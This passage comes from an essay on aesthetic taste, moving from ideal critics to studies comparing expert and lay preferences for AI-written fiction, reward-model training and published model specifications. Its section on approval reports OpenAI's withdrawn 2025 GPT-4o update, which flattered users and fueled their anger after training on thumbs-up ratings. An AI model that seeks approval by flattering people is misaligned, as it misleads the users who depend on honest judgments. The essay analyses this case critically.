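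Still, Nehamas turned only to works that *Olympia* had made him curious about, rather than following Oscar's plan and working through a list of the world's best paintings. How far he and Burchfield went depended on what they already loved, and neither was trying to appreciate everything.

Oliver also can't keep his attachments simply by refusing to change. Nehamas used Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* as an example of a great novel, but he later told Thakkar that after many readings he had tried it again and couldn't finish it. He now feels about it as one might about an old friend one no longer sees. He had also stopped spending much time with the painting *Olympia*, but when he saw it again in Paris, he noticed that the woman is holding the edge of a silk coverlet. He wondered whether she was about to cover herself or had just uncovered herself, and he "had a crush on her again." Oliver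 might similarly return to Radiohead after years of neglect, unless Oscar's training had changed him so much that he could no longer love the band.

### Can ideal critics love anything?

A person would lose less by becoming an ideal critic if ideal critics had great loves of their own. Riggle considers several ways a defender of the ideal might allow for such loves.

Perhaps ideal critics love everything that deserves it, but Riggle can't conceive of anyone who loves Proust, ball gowns, hip hop and death metal. Someone might love the creativity in all of them, but would then miss what is lovable about each in particular. A defender could reply that each critic specializes and loves everything lovable within one genre. Looking for specialists may be a good way to find reliable judges of jazz or lyric poetry, but they wouldn't have access to the whole world of beauty that Oscar promised Oliver.

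Or critics might *imagine* loving what they don't love. Riggle thinks that people's attachments limit how far they can do this, and asks readers to imagine Audrey Hepburn loving death metal. A referee offered a real-life counterexample, the guitarist Marty Friedman, who left the metal band Megadeth to play Japanese pop. Riggle replies that Friedman lost interest in metal and devoted himself to pop, even moving to Japan, so he loved first one and then the other. But one example can't establish that nobody loves both at once, and Riggle's case rests mainly on how hard it is to imagine such people.

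Riggle finds it most promising to say that a critic can fully appreciate a work without loving it, much as a fair-minded person sets friendships aside when making a moral judgment. He still has doubts, because although we can make sense of someone with no personal attachments who knows what is morally right, he suspects that people have access to beauty only through their particular selves. If so, a critic who set her attachments aside would lose something essential to appreciation.

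Riggle's own attitude to Shakespeare suggests a less worrying picture of ideal critics. He regards the plays highly, but they aren't among his great loves, and presumably he isn't missing most of what is good about them. An ideal critic could feel that way about thousands of works and love a few dozen. Riggle's reasons for skepticism, which he says aren't conclusive, don't rule out such a critic. But this critic would have favorites that other ideal critics don't share, so Levinson would have to drop the assumption that produced his paradox.

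### Having a style

Riggle suggests that people could seek out only things they love or could come to love, rather than try to appreciate everything. Their choices would then express their own ideals and values. He thinks this is close to what we admire in people who have style, and that having a style may be a better ideal for aesthetic life than being a critic. He presents this as a suggestion that needs much more work.

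For Nehamas, a style requires choices that fit together, but not so predictably that each new one is more of the same. They must also differ from other people's choices in an interesting way. He thinks bad taste is usually haphazard. He finds Norman Rockwell's paintings trite, but he understands why the critic Dave Hickey admires them, because that admiration fits Hickey's democratic values and the rest of his taste.

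One difficulty is that a person can build a coherent style on poor work. A collector might fill her house with Kinkade's glowing cottages and have clothes, music and a garden that express the same love of coziness. Nehamas accepts this consequence, saying that one can admire a single taste without admiring everything in it. An ideal critic might have a style too, so Oliver can't use style to find out whether Mozart is better than Celine Dion. Riggle doesn't expect him to, since he allows that ideal critics may be good judges of artistic merit even if they are a bad model for how to live.

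A person with a style may still need critics. Oliver doesn't know everything he could love. If he is indifferent to Mozart because he hasn't learned to follow the music, Mozart may belong on his list, and someone like Oscar could help him find out. Riggle also thinks people should sometimes give up an attachment, especially when it rests on a failure of perception or on an ideal that isn't worth having.

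### How far to go

Oliver risks these losses when he *learns to like* what ideal critics like, and mainly when a new taste replaces an old one. He risks nothing he loves by *believing* that *Don Giovanni* is a greater work than any Radiohead album, and if he *chooses* a concert on Oscar's advice, he risks only a disappointing evening. New tastes sometimes replace old ones, as happened with Nguyen's fish sticks, but many people have come to love Mozart without losing what they already loved. So the argument from love gives Oliver a reason to go slowly and to notice whether he is enjoying his old records less, but not a reason to refuse to start.

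The argument does defeat the more ambitious claim that Oliver should make his whole set of preferences match Oscar's. He would need a reason to give up works that matter to him even when his attachment to them isn't based on any mistake. The existence of better works doesn't seem to be reason enough, just as nobody has to drop a friend on meeting someone more admirable.

Hume might not have disagreed, since he allowed for blameless differences in taste. Burchfield's indifference to Italian skies would trouble Hume only if Burchfield had also denied that they were beautiful. Riggle notes that Levinson could allow such differences too, but only by changing his definition of aesthetic personality. Ideal critics could then agree about which works are good and still have different favorites, which would remove most of the paradox.

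Hume's allowance for personal favorites would not remove all of this loss. The favorites he had in mind, such as Ovid and Horace, are authors that good judges admire. Suppose Oliver's favorite record is a mediocre one that he and his brother played every day for a year. He can admit that it is mediocre and still love it. But Levinson's ideal critic prefers all and only what is artistically best, so Oliver would have to stop short of that ideal to keep the record as his favorite.

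## Do expert and ordinary readers want different things from AI writing?

Oliver can follow Oscar's advice about one opera and ignore it about the next. Companies that train AI models to write have less freedom, because they usually train one model for many readers, and the training depends on somebody's judgments of what is good. It would hardly matter whose judgments a company used if expert readers, meaning trained writers and editors, judged AI writing as lay readers do. Researchers have now shown AI writing to both groups.

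### How judgments shape a writing model

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers then commonly adjust it through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any piece of writing. They then adjust the language model so that its writing scores higher. They can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several drafts, and keep the highest-scoring one.

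*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula to turn a reward model's scores into predictions of which story a reader will pick. If story A scores *a* and story B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a reader picks A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as closely as possible. The scores therefore reflect the taste of the people who chose, and a reward model trained on critics' choices could rank the same two stories in the opposite order from one trained on the public's.

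### One experiment, two groups of readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same passages to expert and ordinary readers. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American master's programs in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author being imitated.

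The 28 writers then judged the passages as experts, though never their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online research platform judged them as lay readers. Judges compared one human passage with one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the version that better captured its style. The judges made 10,920 judgments in all.

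For part of the experiment, they *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages that the writers had imitated.

The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread, so the table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. For example, the experts' odds ratio of 1.87 for the quality of the fine-tuned writing means they chose it 58 percent of the time. The percentages for fine-tuned models are the researchers' own, and the rest are converted from their odds ratios in the same way.

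| | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary AI model | about 27% | about 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, ordinary AI model | about 29% | about 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

When the AI passages came from ordinary models, experts preferred the quality of the human passages and lay readers preferred that of the AI passages, a gap of about 30 percentage points. Under the reward formula, a reward model fitted to the experts' choices would score the typical AI passage about one point below its human rival, while one fitted to the lay readers' choices would score it about 0.3 points above. Training on those scores would push the writing in different directions. With fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the AI passages, and the gap in their judgments of quality fell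 to 12 percentage points.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analyzed judges' explanations of their choices from what appears to be the same experiment, with 131 lay judges. Lay readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and organization. They often praised a passage for being easy to follow or for moving them, without discussing how it did so. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

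Clichés seem to explain part of the disagreement. A program for detecting AI writing flagged 97 percent of the ordinary models' passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose an ordinary model's passage the more machine-like the program rated it, while lay readers' choices varied much less with the rating. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the effect on experts before fine-tuning and almost none afterward. The experts resemble Sancho's kinsmen, who tasted the iron and leather in the wine. The experiment doesn't show whether lay readers missed the clichés or noticed them and didn't mind.

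The choice of judges may explain part of the gap. The experts compared AI passages with their peers' work, so some may have favored prose written the way their programs teach. The human writers were also imitating other people, which may not bring out their best work. And 450-word passages are too short to test whether a model can sustain a plot.

### When the groups read different stories

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found what looks like a much larger gap in *The Reader is the Metric*, which combined five earlier datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers. Business students favored the AI text in 57.6 percent of comparisons, while a group of critics and professional writers favored it in 2.2 percent.

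But these groups read different texts. The business students compared film synopses from a small AI model with ones by average writers. The critics and writers compared stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker*. In another dataset, six literary experts compared GPT-4's synopses with those of the novelist Patricio Pron and favored GPT-4's in 13 percent of comparisons. Business students might well have preferred Pron and *The New Yorker* too. Some of the 55-point difference must be due to the skill of the human writers, but we can't tell how much from these data.

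The researchers learned more by examining what each reader responded to. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, range of topics and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict that reader's preferences from these features, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. Although the grouping used no information about expertise, it produced one group of mostly lay readers and another of mostly experts, with ten literature students spread across both. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered more in the lay group, while thematic range, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more in the expert group.

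Since everyone in a dataset judged stories from the same collection, the sorting could partly reflect the stories instead of the readers. However, the sorting still put most of the readers from the two lay datasets together, even though one dataset contained short synopses and the other more than a thousand varied stories. That is moderate evidence for a real difference in what expert and lay readers value. Such a difference also fits the explanations judges gave in the experiment with the 28 writers.

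### What lay readers enjoy

In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, people without expertise in poetry liked GPT-3.5's poems more than human ones, apparently because the AI poems were more straightforward. When asked to tell the two apart, they were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry.

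*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a similar result. Readers who didn't know where the poems came from gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18, though they read only ten poems. Ratings were 0.81 points higher when readers were told that named poets had written the poems than when they were told that an AI program had. Blind tests remove the effect of these labels, but people usually know who wrote what they are reading.

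In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) asked 101 online participants to compare ten pairs of very short stories. One story in each pair had won a prize in a fiction competition, and GPT-4o had written the other from the same premise. Participants enjoyed the AI story more in 67 percent of their choices.

They also picked the "kitschier" story in each pair, after choosing a definition of kitsch from a list of four. Those who defined it as emotionally charged writing chose the AI story 85 percent of the time. When people defined it as writing that is easy to take in, they enjoyed the AI story 80 percent of the time if they found it kitschier and 52 percent if they didn't. So at least some lay readers noticed the quality that critics complain about and liked the story more when it was there. By contrast, people who defined kitsch as bad art enjoyed the AI story 91 percent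 of the time when they found the human one kitschier, and 29 percent when they found the AI one kitschier.

These results make it harder to treat ordinary readers' preferences as a failure of delicacy. A reader can see that a story is sentimental and want a sentimental story. Enjoyment is also different from quality, as the wine tastings suggested. Klinge and colleagues warn researchers not to measure the artistic value of AI writing by asking only which version people like.

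They argue that preference training causes the kitsch, because a reward model that learns what people like will promote writing with mass appeal. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, since they had no version of GPT-4o without preference training for comparison. They also note that next-word prediction by itself favors conventional phrases.

Lay readers' preference for AI writing is sometimes small. More than 86,000 people took a 2026 *New York Times* quiz comparing human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI writing. FlowingData (2026), a statistics site, notes that the passages were short and isolated, and expects that longer ones would favor human writers for now.

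### Do experts agree with one another?

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If readers choose each of two options equally often, two readers agree about 70 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.41 and about 54 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.08.

In the experiment with ordinary AI models, agreement about writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers. With fine-tuned models, it rose to 0.67 among experts but only to 0.12 among lay readers. So the experts shared a good deal of their taste but still disagreed about many pairs.

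Experts agree less when they judge particular features of a story. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 for an earlier study in which three experts gave each of 48 stories a pass or fail on tests of features such as coherence and pacing. Agreement may also depend on the writer. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short fiction in Spanish, literary experts agreed more about an established author's texts than about an emerging writer's.

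The low figure for lay readers means that one reader's choice barely predicted another's, so the 57 percent in the table doesn't describe a taste that most of them share. Some may have read carelessly, although the researchers required written explanations and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Others may have wanted different things, as Hume's young admirer of Ovid and older admirer of Tacitus do. A reward model trained on lay choices would learn the small overall preference that remains once those differences cancel out, and might suit few individual readers very well.

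As with the ideal critics, the experts' closer agreement doesn't by itself give them authority, and they may agree because they trained in a handful of similar programs. Being more numerous doesn't give lay readers authority either. These studies measure what each group chooses, not whose preference *ought* to count, and Levinson's question about Oscar and Oliver also applies to the 28 writers and 516 lay readers.

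Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many felt that they could no longer trust their ability to recognize good writing, and some began to question their criteria for it. Readers can reasonably care who wrote a story and why, but a judge who changes her standard of good prose because of who wrote it shows the kind of prejudice that Hume wanted critics to be free from.

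### Training on experts' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built a reward model from experts' corrections. They used 1,282 AI-drafted paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and assumed that each edited version was better than its draft. The writers had also scored paragraphs from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, and it matched the human choice 74 percent of the time overall. GPT-4o, asked to pick the better text, matched it 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, largely because it preferred AI writing to human writing. But four of the five datasets recorded experts' choices. On the fifth, which recorded votes by the public in an online chatbot comparison, the expert-trained model matched the human choice 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

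The votes may just be hard to predict, so this result doesn't establish that the two groups have unrelated tastes. No other system in the test reached 60 percent on the votes, and the responses were much more varied than the polished paragraphs in the training data.

To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers had AI models draft 100 short texts and produce 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit, without knowing which was which. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55 percent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 percent of the time when they differed by more than three points. So a model trained on expert judgments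 can make choices that other experts mostly accept. No lay readers ranked these texts, so the test doesn't show whether they would like the improvements.

Edits mostly teach a model about faults. The researchers acknowledged that their reward model had not fully learned to reward excellent human writing, so for a later comparison they added 180 human paragraphs to the training data. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10 and every published paragraph by a student writer 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, well above the AI models. This is weak evidence that it recognized literary merit, because the researchers had assigned the training scores by reputation. Their method is a numerical version of Levinson's argument from masterworks, and it has the same difficulty separating merit from prestige.

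More recent projects try to capture experts' reasoning as well as their choices. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a choice between two texts shows which one an expert prefers but reveals little about why, and describes fine-tuning a model on experts' step-by-step reasoning instead. It dismisses most crowd judgments as shallow preferences without reasons. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for stories that explains its judgments, so that the explanations can guide training.

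Sometimes the expert is another AI model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 grades a much smaller model's short stories out of 100. This is cheap and fairly consistent, with repeated grades for one story typically differing by four or five points. But consistent grades may not match human experts' grades, as GPT-4o's preference for AI prose showed, so a developer who wanted expert taste would still have to check the model's grades against people's.

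### Training on crowd votes

LitBench, by Fein and colleagues, uses votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing.

Raw votes are a poor guide to preference because stories posted earlier have more time to collect them, so the researchers used only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, required a clear difference between the two totals, and balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. The best reward models trained on these pairs predicted the winner 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best general AI model they tried. In the 50 pairs the researchers read themselves, the winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising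 humor.

They then had AI models write new stories for 40 prompts and asked 46 online workers to compare the reward model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. The workers chose the high-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the low-scoring one 41 percent, a small advantage for the best story over the worst. The forum's votes reflect the taste of one community, which likes twists and may not be typical of readers in general. Its voters choose to spend their free time on amateur fiction, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

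Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, combined votes and readership figures with other evidence. Only about 6,000 of their roughly 100,000 training pairs compare two human stories by popularity. For about 40,000 others, they assumed the better story was the one written by a person or by an AI guided by a person's version. Another AI model chose the better story in most of the rest. On their own test, their best reward model picked the right story out of four 75 percent of the time. The model trained on experts' edits scored 24 percent, about the same as guessing.

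That result is weaker evidence about experts and crowds than it seems. AI models produced most of the rankings used in the test, and people then checked them, so the expert-trained model failed to match a mixture of machine and human taste. It was also trained on paragraphs rather than whole stories.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that popular taste is harder to spell out than expert taste, even though lay readers mention simple things like flow. The study gathered 317 million judgments from seven fields, including prizes, magazine selections and upvotes for fiction. In each field, it compared a model trained on the full texts with one given only each text's scores on criteria people can put into words, such as economy of language. These criteria accounted for expert selections best and community votes worst. The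 gap between the two models also tended to widen as more people took part in a judgment.

So a developer could put a fair amount of what prize juries want in a grading guide, but would probably need votes to learn what a crowd wants. The researchers also found that giving more weight to stated criteria made a model lose some of the preferences nobody had managed to state. Similarly, people changed their minds about jam when they had to explain their choices. Fein and colleagues saw this effect in reward models too, which were right only 72 percent of the time when they had to reason before choosing a story. However, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reasoning made reward models considerably more accurate on other writing comparisons, so the effect may depend on the texts or on how the models learn to reason.

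### Does the gap close?

The gap between expert and ordinary readers fell from 30 points to 12 in the experiment with the 28 writers, which is the best sign that better AI writing brings their preferences closer. But the experiment compared two ways of using models of the same generation, not older models with newer ones, and the two sets of passages covered different numbers of authors. Stronger models have also long since replaced the ones it used. To find out whether the gap is shrinking, researchers would need to show the same readers writing from successive models.

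In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates couldn't reliably tell poems by established poets from poems by an AI model that had been through a poetry workshop. They labeled 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the AI poems as human. This suggests that some literary training is no longer enough to spot AI poetry, but nobody asked these readers which poems they preferred.

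Even if the gap between expert and lay preferences shrinks, the two groups could still want different things. Experts might choose a passage from a fine-tuned model for its voice, while lay readers might choose it because it flows. They would then disagree again about a passage with only one of these merits.

Even so, results from the fine-tuned models suggest that AI writing can please experts without displeasing everyone else. Training the models on acclaimed authors' books made both experts and lay readers choose the AI passages more often, even though no one had taught the lay readers to like this writing.

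These studies did not follow readers as their taste developed, so it is unknown whether lay readers would come to share the rest of the experts' preferences. The literature students fell between the two groups, which suggests that training may change taste, but there were only ten of them, and they may have had unusual tastes before they enrolled. A proper test would give some lay readers a year of practice and comparison, leave others alone, and then have both groups judge the same new stories. It should count the people who dropped out, which the imaginary opera course did not do, and ask everyone how much they enjoyed the stories as well as which were better written.

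## Should a model be trained toward expert taste or its users' taste?

A company takes a side on Levinson's question when it chooses whose ratings to train a writing model on. Training on experts' ratings assumes that users have some reason to want what experts want, while training on users' ratings assumes that they have no such reason or that it is too weak to matter. Philosophers have answered Oliver by appealing to richer experience, enjoyment or the merit of good works, and each answer supports a different way of using ratings.

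### Rewards that take time

If experts matter because they have found more rewarding experiences, their ratings should count only where users could come to share the reward. Suppose experts favor a story whose quiet opening is more rewarding on a second reading. If a user would read it twice and love it the second time, her rating after one reading doesn't reflect most of what the story offers her. But if she only wants something for a twenty-minute train ride and will never reread it, she won't get the reward the experts had in mind. People also use writing models for emails and summaries, which hardly anyone reads twice.

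A developer could test which case is more common. It could randomly give some users the stories that experts prefer and others the stories that most users prefer, ask for ratings right away, and ask again after a month or a second reading. If ratings of the experts' stories rose relative to ratings of the popular ones, that would be good evidence that users can learn to enjoy what experts enjoy. If they didn't, these users might be unable to get that enjoyment, or might need years of practice that they never agreed to. As with the imaginary opera course, the developer would also have to count the people who dropped out.

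Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried something similar with practical advice in *RLHS* (2025). Evaluators saw a plausible simulated outcome of a model's advice, such as what happened after a purchase, before rating the advice. Models trained on these ratings helped people reach their goals better than models trained on first impressions. Simulating how someone's taste will develop is probably much harder than simulating the discovery that a new television lacks a feature, so for fiction a developer would mostly have to wait for real readers.

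### Approval on the spot

If enjoyment is what matters, users' own ratings are the natural target, and experts are useful only as predictors of what users will enjoy. The problem is that users can overvalue an answer. A user who shares a weak poem and hears that it is ready to publish may enjoy the answer a great deal, but only because she wrongly believes the poem is ready.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update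 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the update's release, a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, and later called this "the wrong call." Willison (2025) quotes the company's earlier explanation that "we focused too much on short-term feedback."

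The episode gives only limited support to expert taste, because these experts were experienced model designers, not literary critics, and flattery is a failure of honesty at least as much as of taste. Feedback from ordinary users also helped OpenAI see the problem once the update had reached everyone. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against relying on *immediate* approval than against relying on users' approval. It is also not a clean test of thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says that such ratings are often useful.

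In defending hedonism, Nguyen and Strohl argued that pleasure based on a mistake tends to leave people worse off later. For example, a person who quits her job because a chatbot praised her business plan may soon regret it. A developer who cares about enjoyment therefore has reason to give less weight to a rating that a user would take back once she understood what she was rating.

### Good work and what the user asked for

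Suppose Oliver asks for a silly limerick for his brother's birthday. A sonnet might be a better poem, but that is no reason to give him one. Which poem to choose also depends on facts about the person choosing, and Oliver supplied those facts when he asked for a limerick. The appeal to merit does support giving him a good limerick, with a clean rhythm and a surprising last line.

What counts as good writing also depends on what people use it for. Lopes points out that expertise is specialized, and someone who has written a hundred eulogies may judge a eulogy better than a prize-winning novelist would. A developer aiming for quality would therefore want different experts for thrillers, wedding speeches and poems.

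Merit should count for more when a model gives feedback on people's writing than when it writes for them. If Oliver asks whether his limerick is good, he wants a true belief about it, and good judges' ratings are better evidence of its quality than how much the answer would please him. When he asks the model for a limerick, he has already chosen what he wants to read. If he asks for help learning to like difficult poetry, the model can reasonably give him poems he doesn't enjoy yet. But if he hasn't asked for this help, a developer who trained the model to raise his taste gradually would be trying to change him without his agreement.

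### Two drafts and a weight

Suppose a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the model produces two drafts. Draft A scores 8 out of 10 with experts and 5 with users, while draft B scores 4 with experts and 7 with users. A developer who gives the experts a weight of *w* and the users the remaining 1 − *w* gets these totals:

- Draft A: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*
- Draft B: 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*

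Draft A wins if 5 + 3*w* is greater than 7 − 3*w*, that is, if *w* is greater than one third. With equal weights, A wins by 6.5 to 5.5.

The developer can't determine what *w* should be from these ratings, and collecting another million would only make the four averages more precise.

The threshold of one third is the users' gap divided by the sum of the two gaps, or 2/(2 + 4). It is right only if a point from a user means as much as a point from an expert. But users may bunch their scores more closely than experts do, so that their two-point gap expresses as strong a preference as the experts' four-point gap. Doubling the users' gap to allow for this raises the threshold to 4/(4 + 4), or one half.

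A developer who has already decided to aim at users' enjoyment over time can check how well experts' and users' first ratings predict users' ratings a month later. If the best prediction gives experts a weight of 0.2, draft A's predicted later rating is 5.6 and draft B's is 6.4, so she should supply B. But this weight only measures how well experts predict what users will enjoy. She can estimate it from data because she has already decided whose enjoyment counts and when.

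### A critic advises, a model supplies

When Oscar recommends *Don Giovanni*, Oliver still decides whether to go, but a user who asks a model for a story just gets one. She doesn't see the draft that scored lower and may not know that anyone's taste ruled it out, so she can't weigh the experts' advice against her own experience. Arguments for letting critics guide people's choices depend on people still making those choices, so they are much weaker if the developer has already chosen.

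Models also supply text to many people at once. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports OpenAI's view that no single default could satisfy all of its 500 million users, and it has gained users since. If a newspaper critic can't hear what is good in rap, her readers can find another critic. A similar failing in a popular model would affect many first drafts on the same day, and most of their readers would have no way to notice what was missing.

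Supplying text on this scale could also make readers' ratings a less reliable guide to quality. Cutting's experiments suggest that exposure shapes liking. If so, people who read AI prose every day might rate it more highly partly because it is familiar, and developers would then train the next model on those ratings. Agreement among these readers would be weak evidence of merit, because their opinions would not be independent.

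A user is often the author as well as a reader. If Nora asks a model for help with a letter to her grandmother, her grandmother will read it as Nora's. An expert might admire an unexpected metaphor that Nora would never use, but it would be a flaw in the letter because it reflects someone else's taste.

One advantage a model has over a critic is that it can easily produce another draft, whereas Oscar can't write Oliver a different opera.

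### Does AI assistance make writing more alike?

Nehamas dreaded a world in which everyone shares one taste. Critics' advice seemed unlikely to bring it about, but a few widely used AI suppliers might move people closer to it. Several experiments have measured whether help from AI makes writing more uniform.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them use one or more story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas higher on average, and the least creative writers improved the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than the ones people wrote alone. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, even though readers as a group ended up with less variety.

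*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2024) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The essays were noticeably more alike only with InstructGPT, and the similarity came from the model's contributions, since the parts people wrote themselves stayed just as varied. This suggests that training on people's judgments was responsible, although the study compared only two models.

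AI suggestions can also push writing toward one culture's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha studied 118 people in India and the United States who wrote about topics such as food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Switching to another company's model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and got strikingly similar answers. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

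These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the mathematics gives a reason to expect some narrowing from any training on a single score. A common method rewards high scores and penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. If training fully succeeds at this, the model produces each text with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

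Suppose the original model writes plain and ornate stories equally often, and 57 percent of raters prefer plain ones. Under LitBench's reward formula, plain stories then score about 0.28 points higher. If β is 1, the trained model writes plain stories 57 percent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer them. If β is 0.1, it writes them 94 percent of the time, so the 43 percent of raters who prefer ornate stories would get one only 6 percent of the time.

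Replacing users with experts would not solve this and could make it worse, because experts agree with one another more than users do. If 73 percent of experts preferred ornate stories, the score gap would be about one point, and with a β of 0.1 more than 99.9 percent of the stories would be ornate. A developer who wants variety has to reward variety directly, keep the penalty strong, or use more than one score.

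### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told them to respect "individual tastes" in matters of personal preference, such as a user's liking for anchovy ice cream. It made as many instructions as possible into weak defaults that context could override. For instance, a user who asks for realistic pirate talk implicitly overrides the default against swearing. In a passage about controversial topics, OpenAI added that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it."

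OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and letting style adapt to what people prefer. This clearly moves toward users' taste in how a model writes, but OpenAI does not extend it to everything a model tells people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model still should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

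In the new version, OpenAI also warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. One is a model that "optimizes for immediate approval," as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did, and the other is a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret an angry email. A model can raise that possibility, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. This is a sensible response to Kieran's doubt that anyone can know what a person's ideal self would like, since the model can ask the actual person. Mowshowitz objects instead that the guidance OpenAI retired as style included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which in his view were never just style.

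Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar line between being helpful and "pleasing the user" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026). *Claude's Constitution* accepts people's reliance on a model when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson, but it is different if she has said she wants to improve. The same reasoning would apply to someone who wants a finished story and someone who wants to become a better writer.

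They also give the example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay and probably doesn't want substantial changes to its content. In another example, a model fixing one bug in a program should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Together, these examples suggest that when an expert would cut a sentimental last paragraph that the user likes, the model should mention the problem and leave the paragraph alone.

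Askell and colleagues also worry about paternalism. To serve people's long-term good without imposing a view of it, they point to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be good for someone, according to which flattery is corrosive and moralizing is disrespectful. This is a sort of test of time for conduct. Like the test of time for art, it works better for ruling out plain failures than for choosing between draft A and draft B.

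Both companies give more weight to what users would endorse after reflection than to their first reactions. Models don't always meet the aims in such documents. In an evaluation that covered much more than style, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with an earlier version of its Model Spec 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

### Four policies

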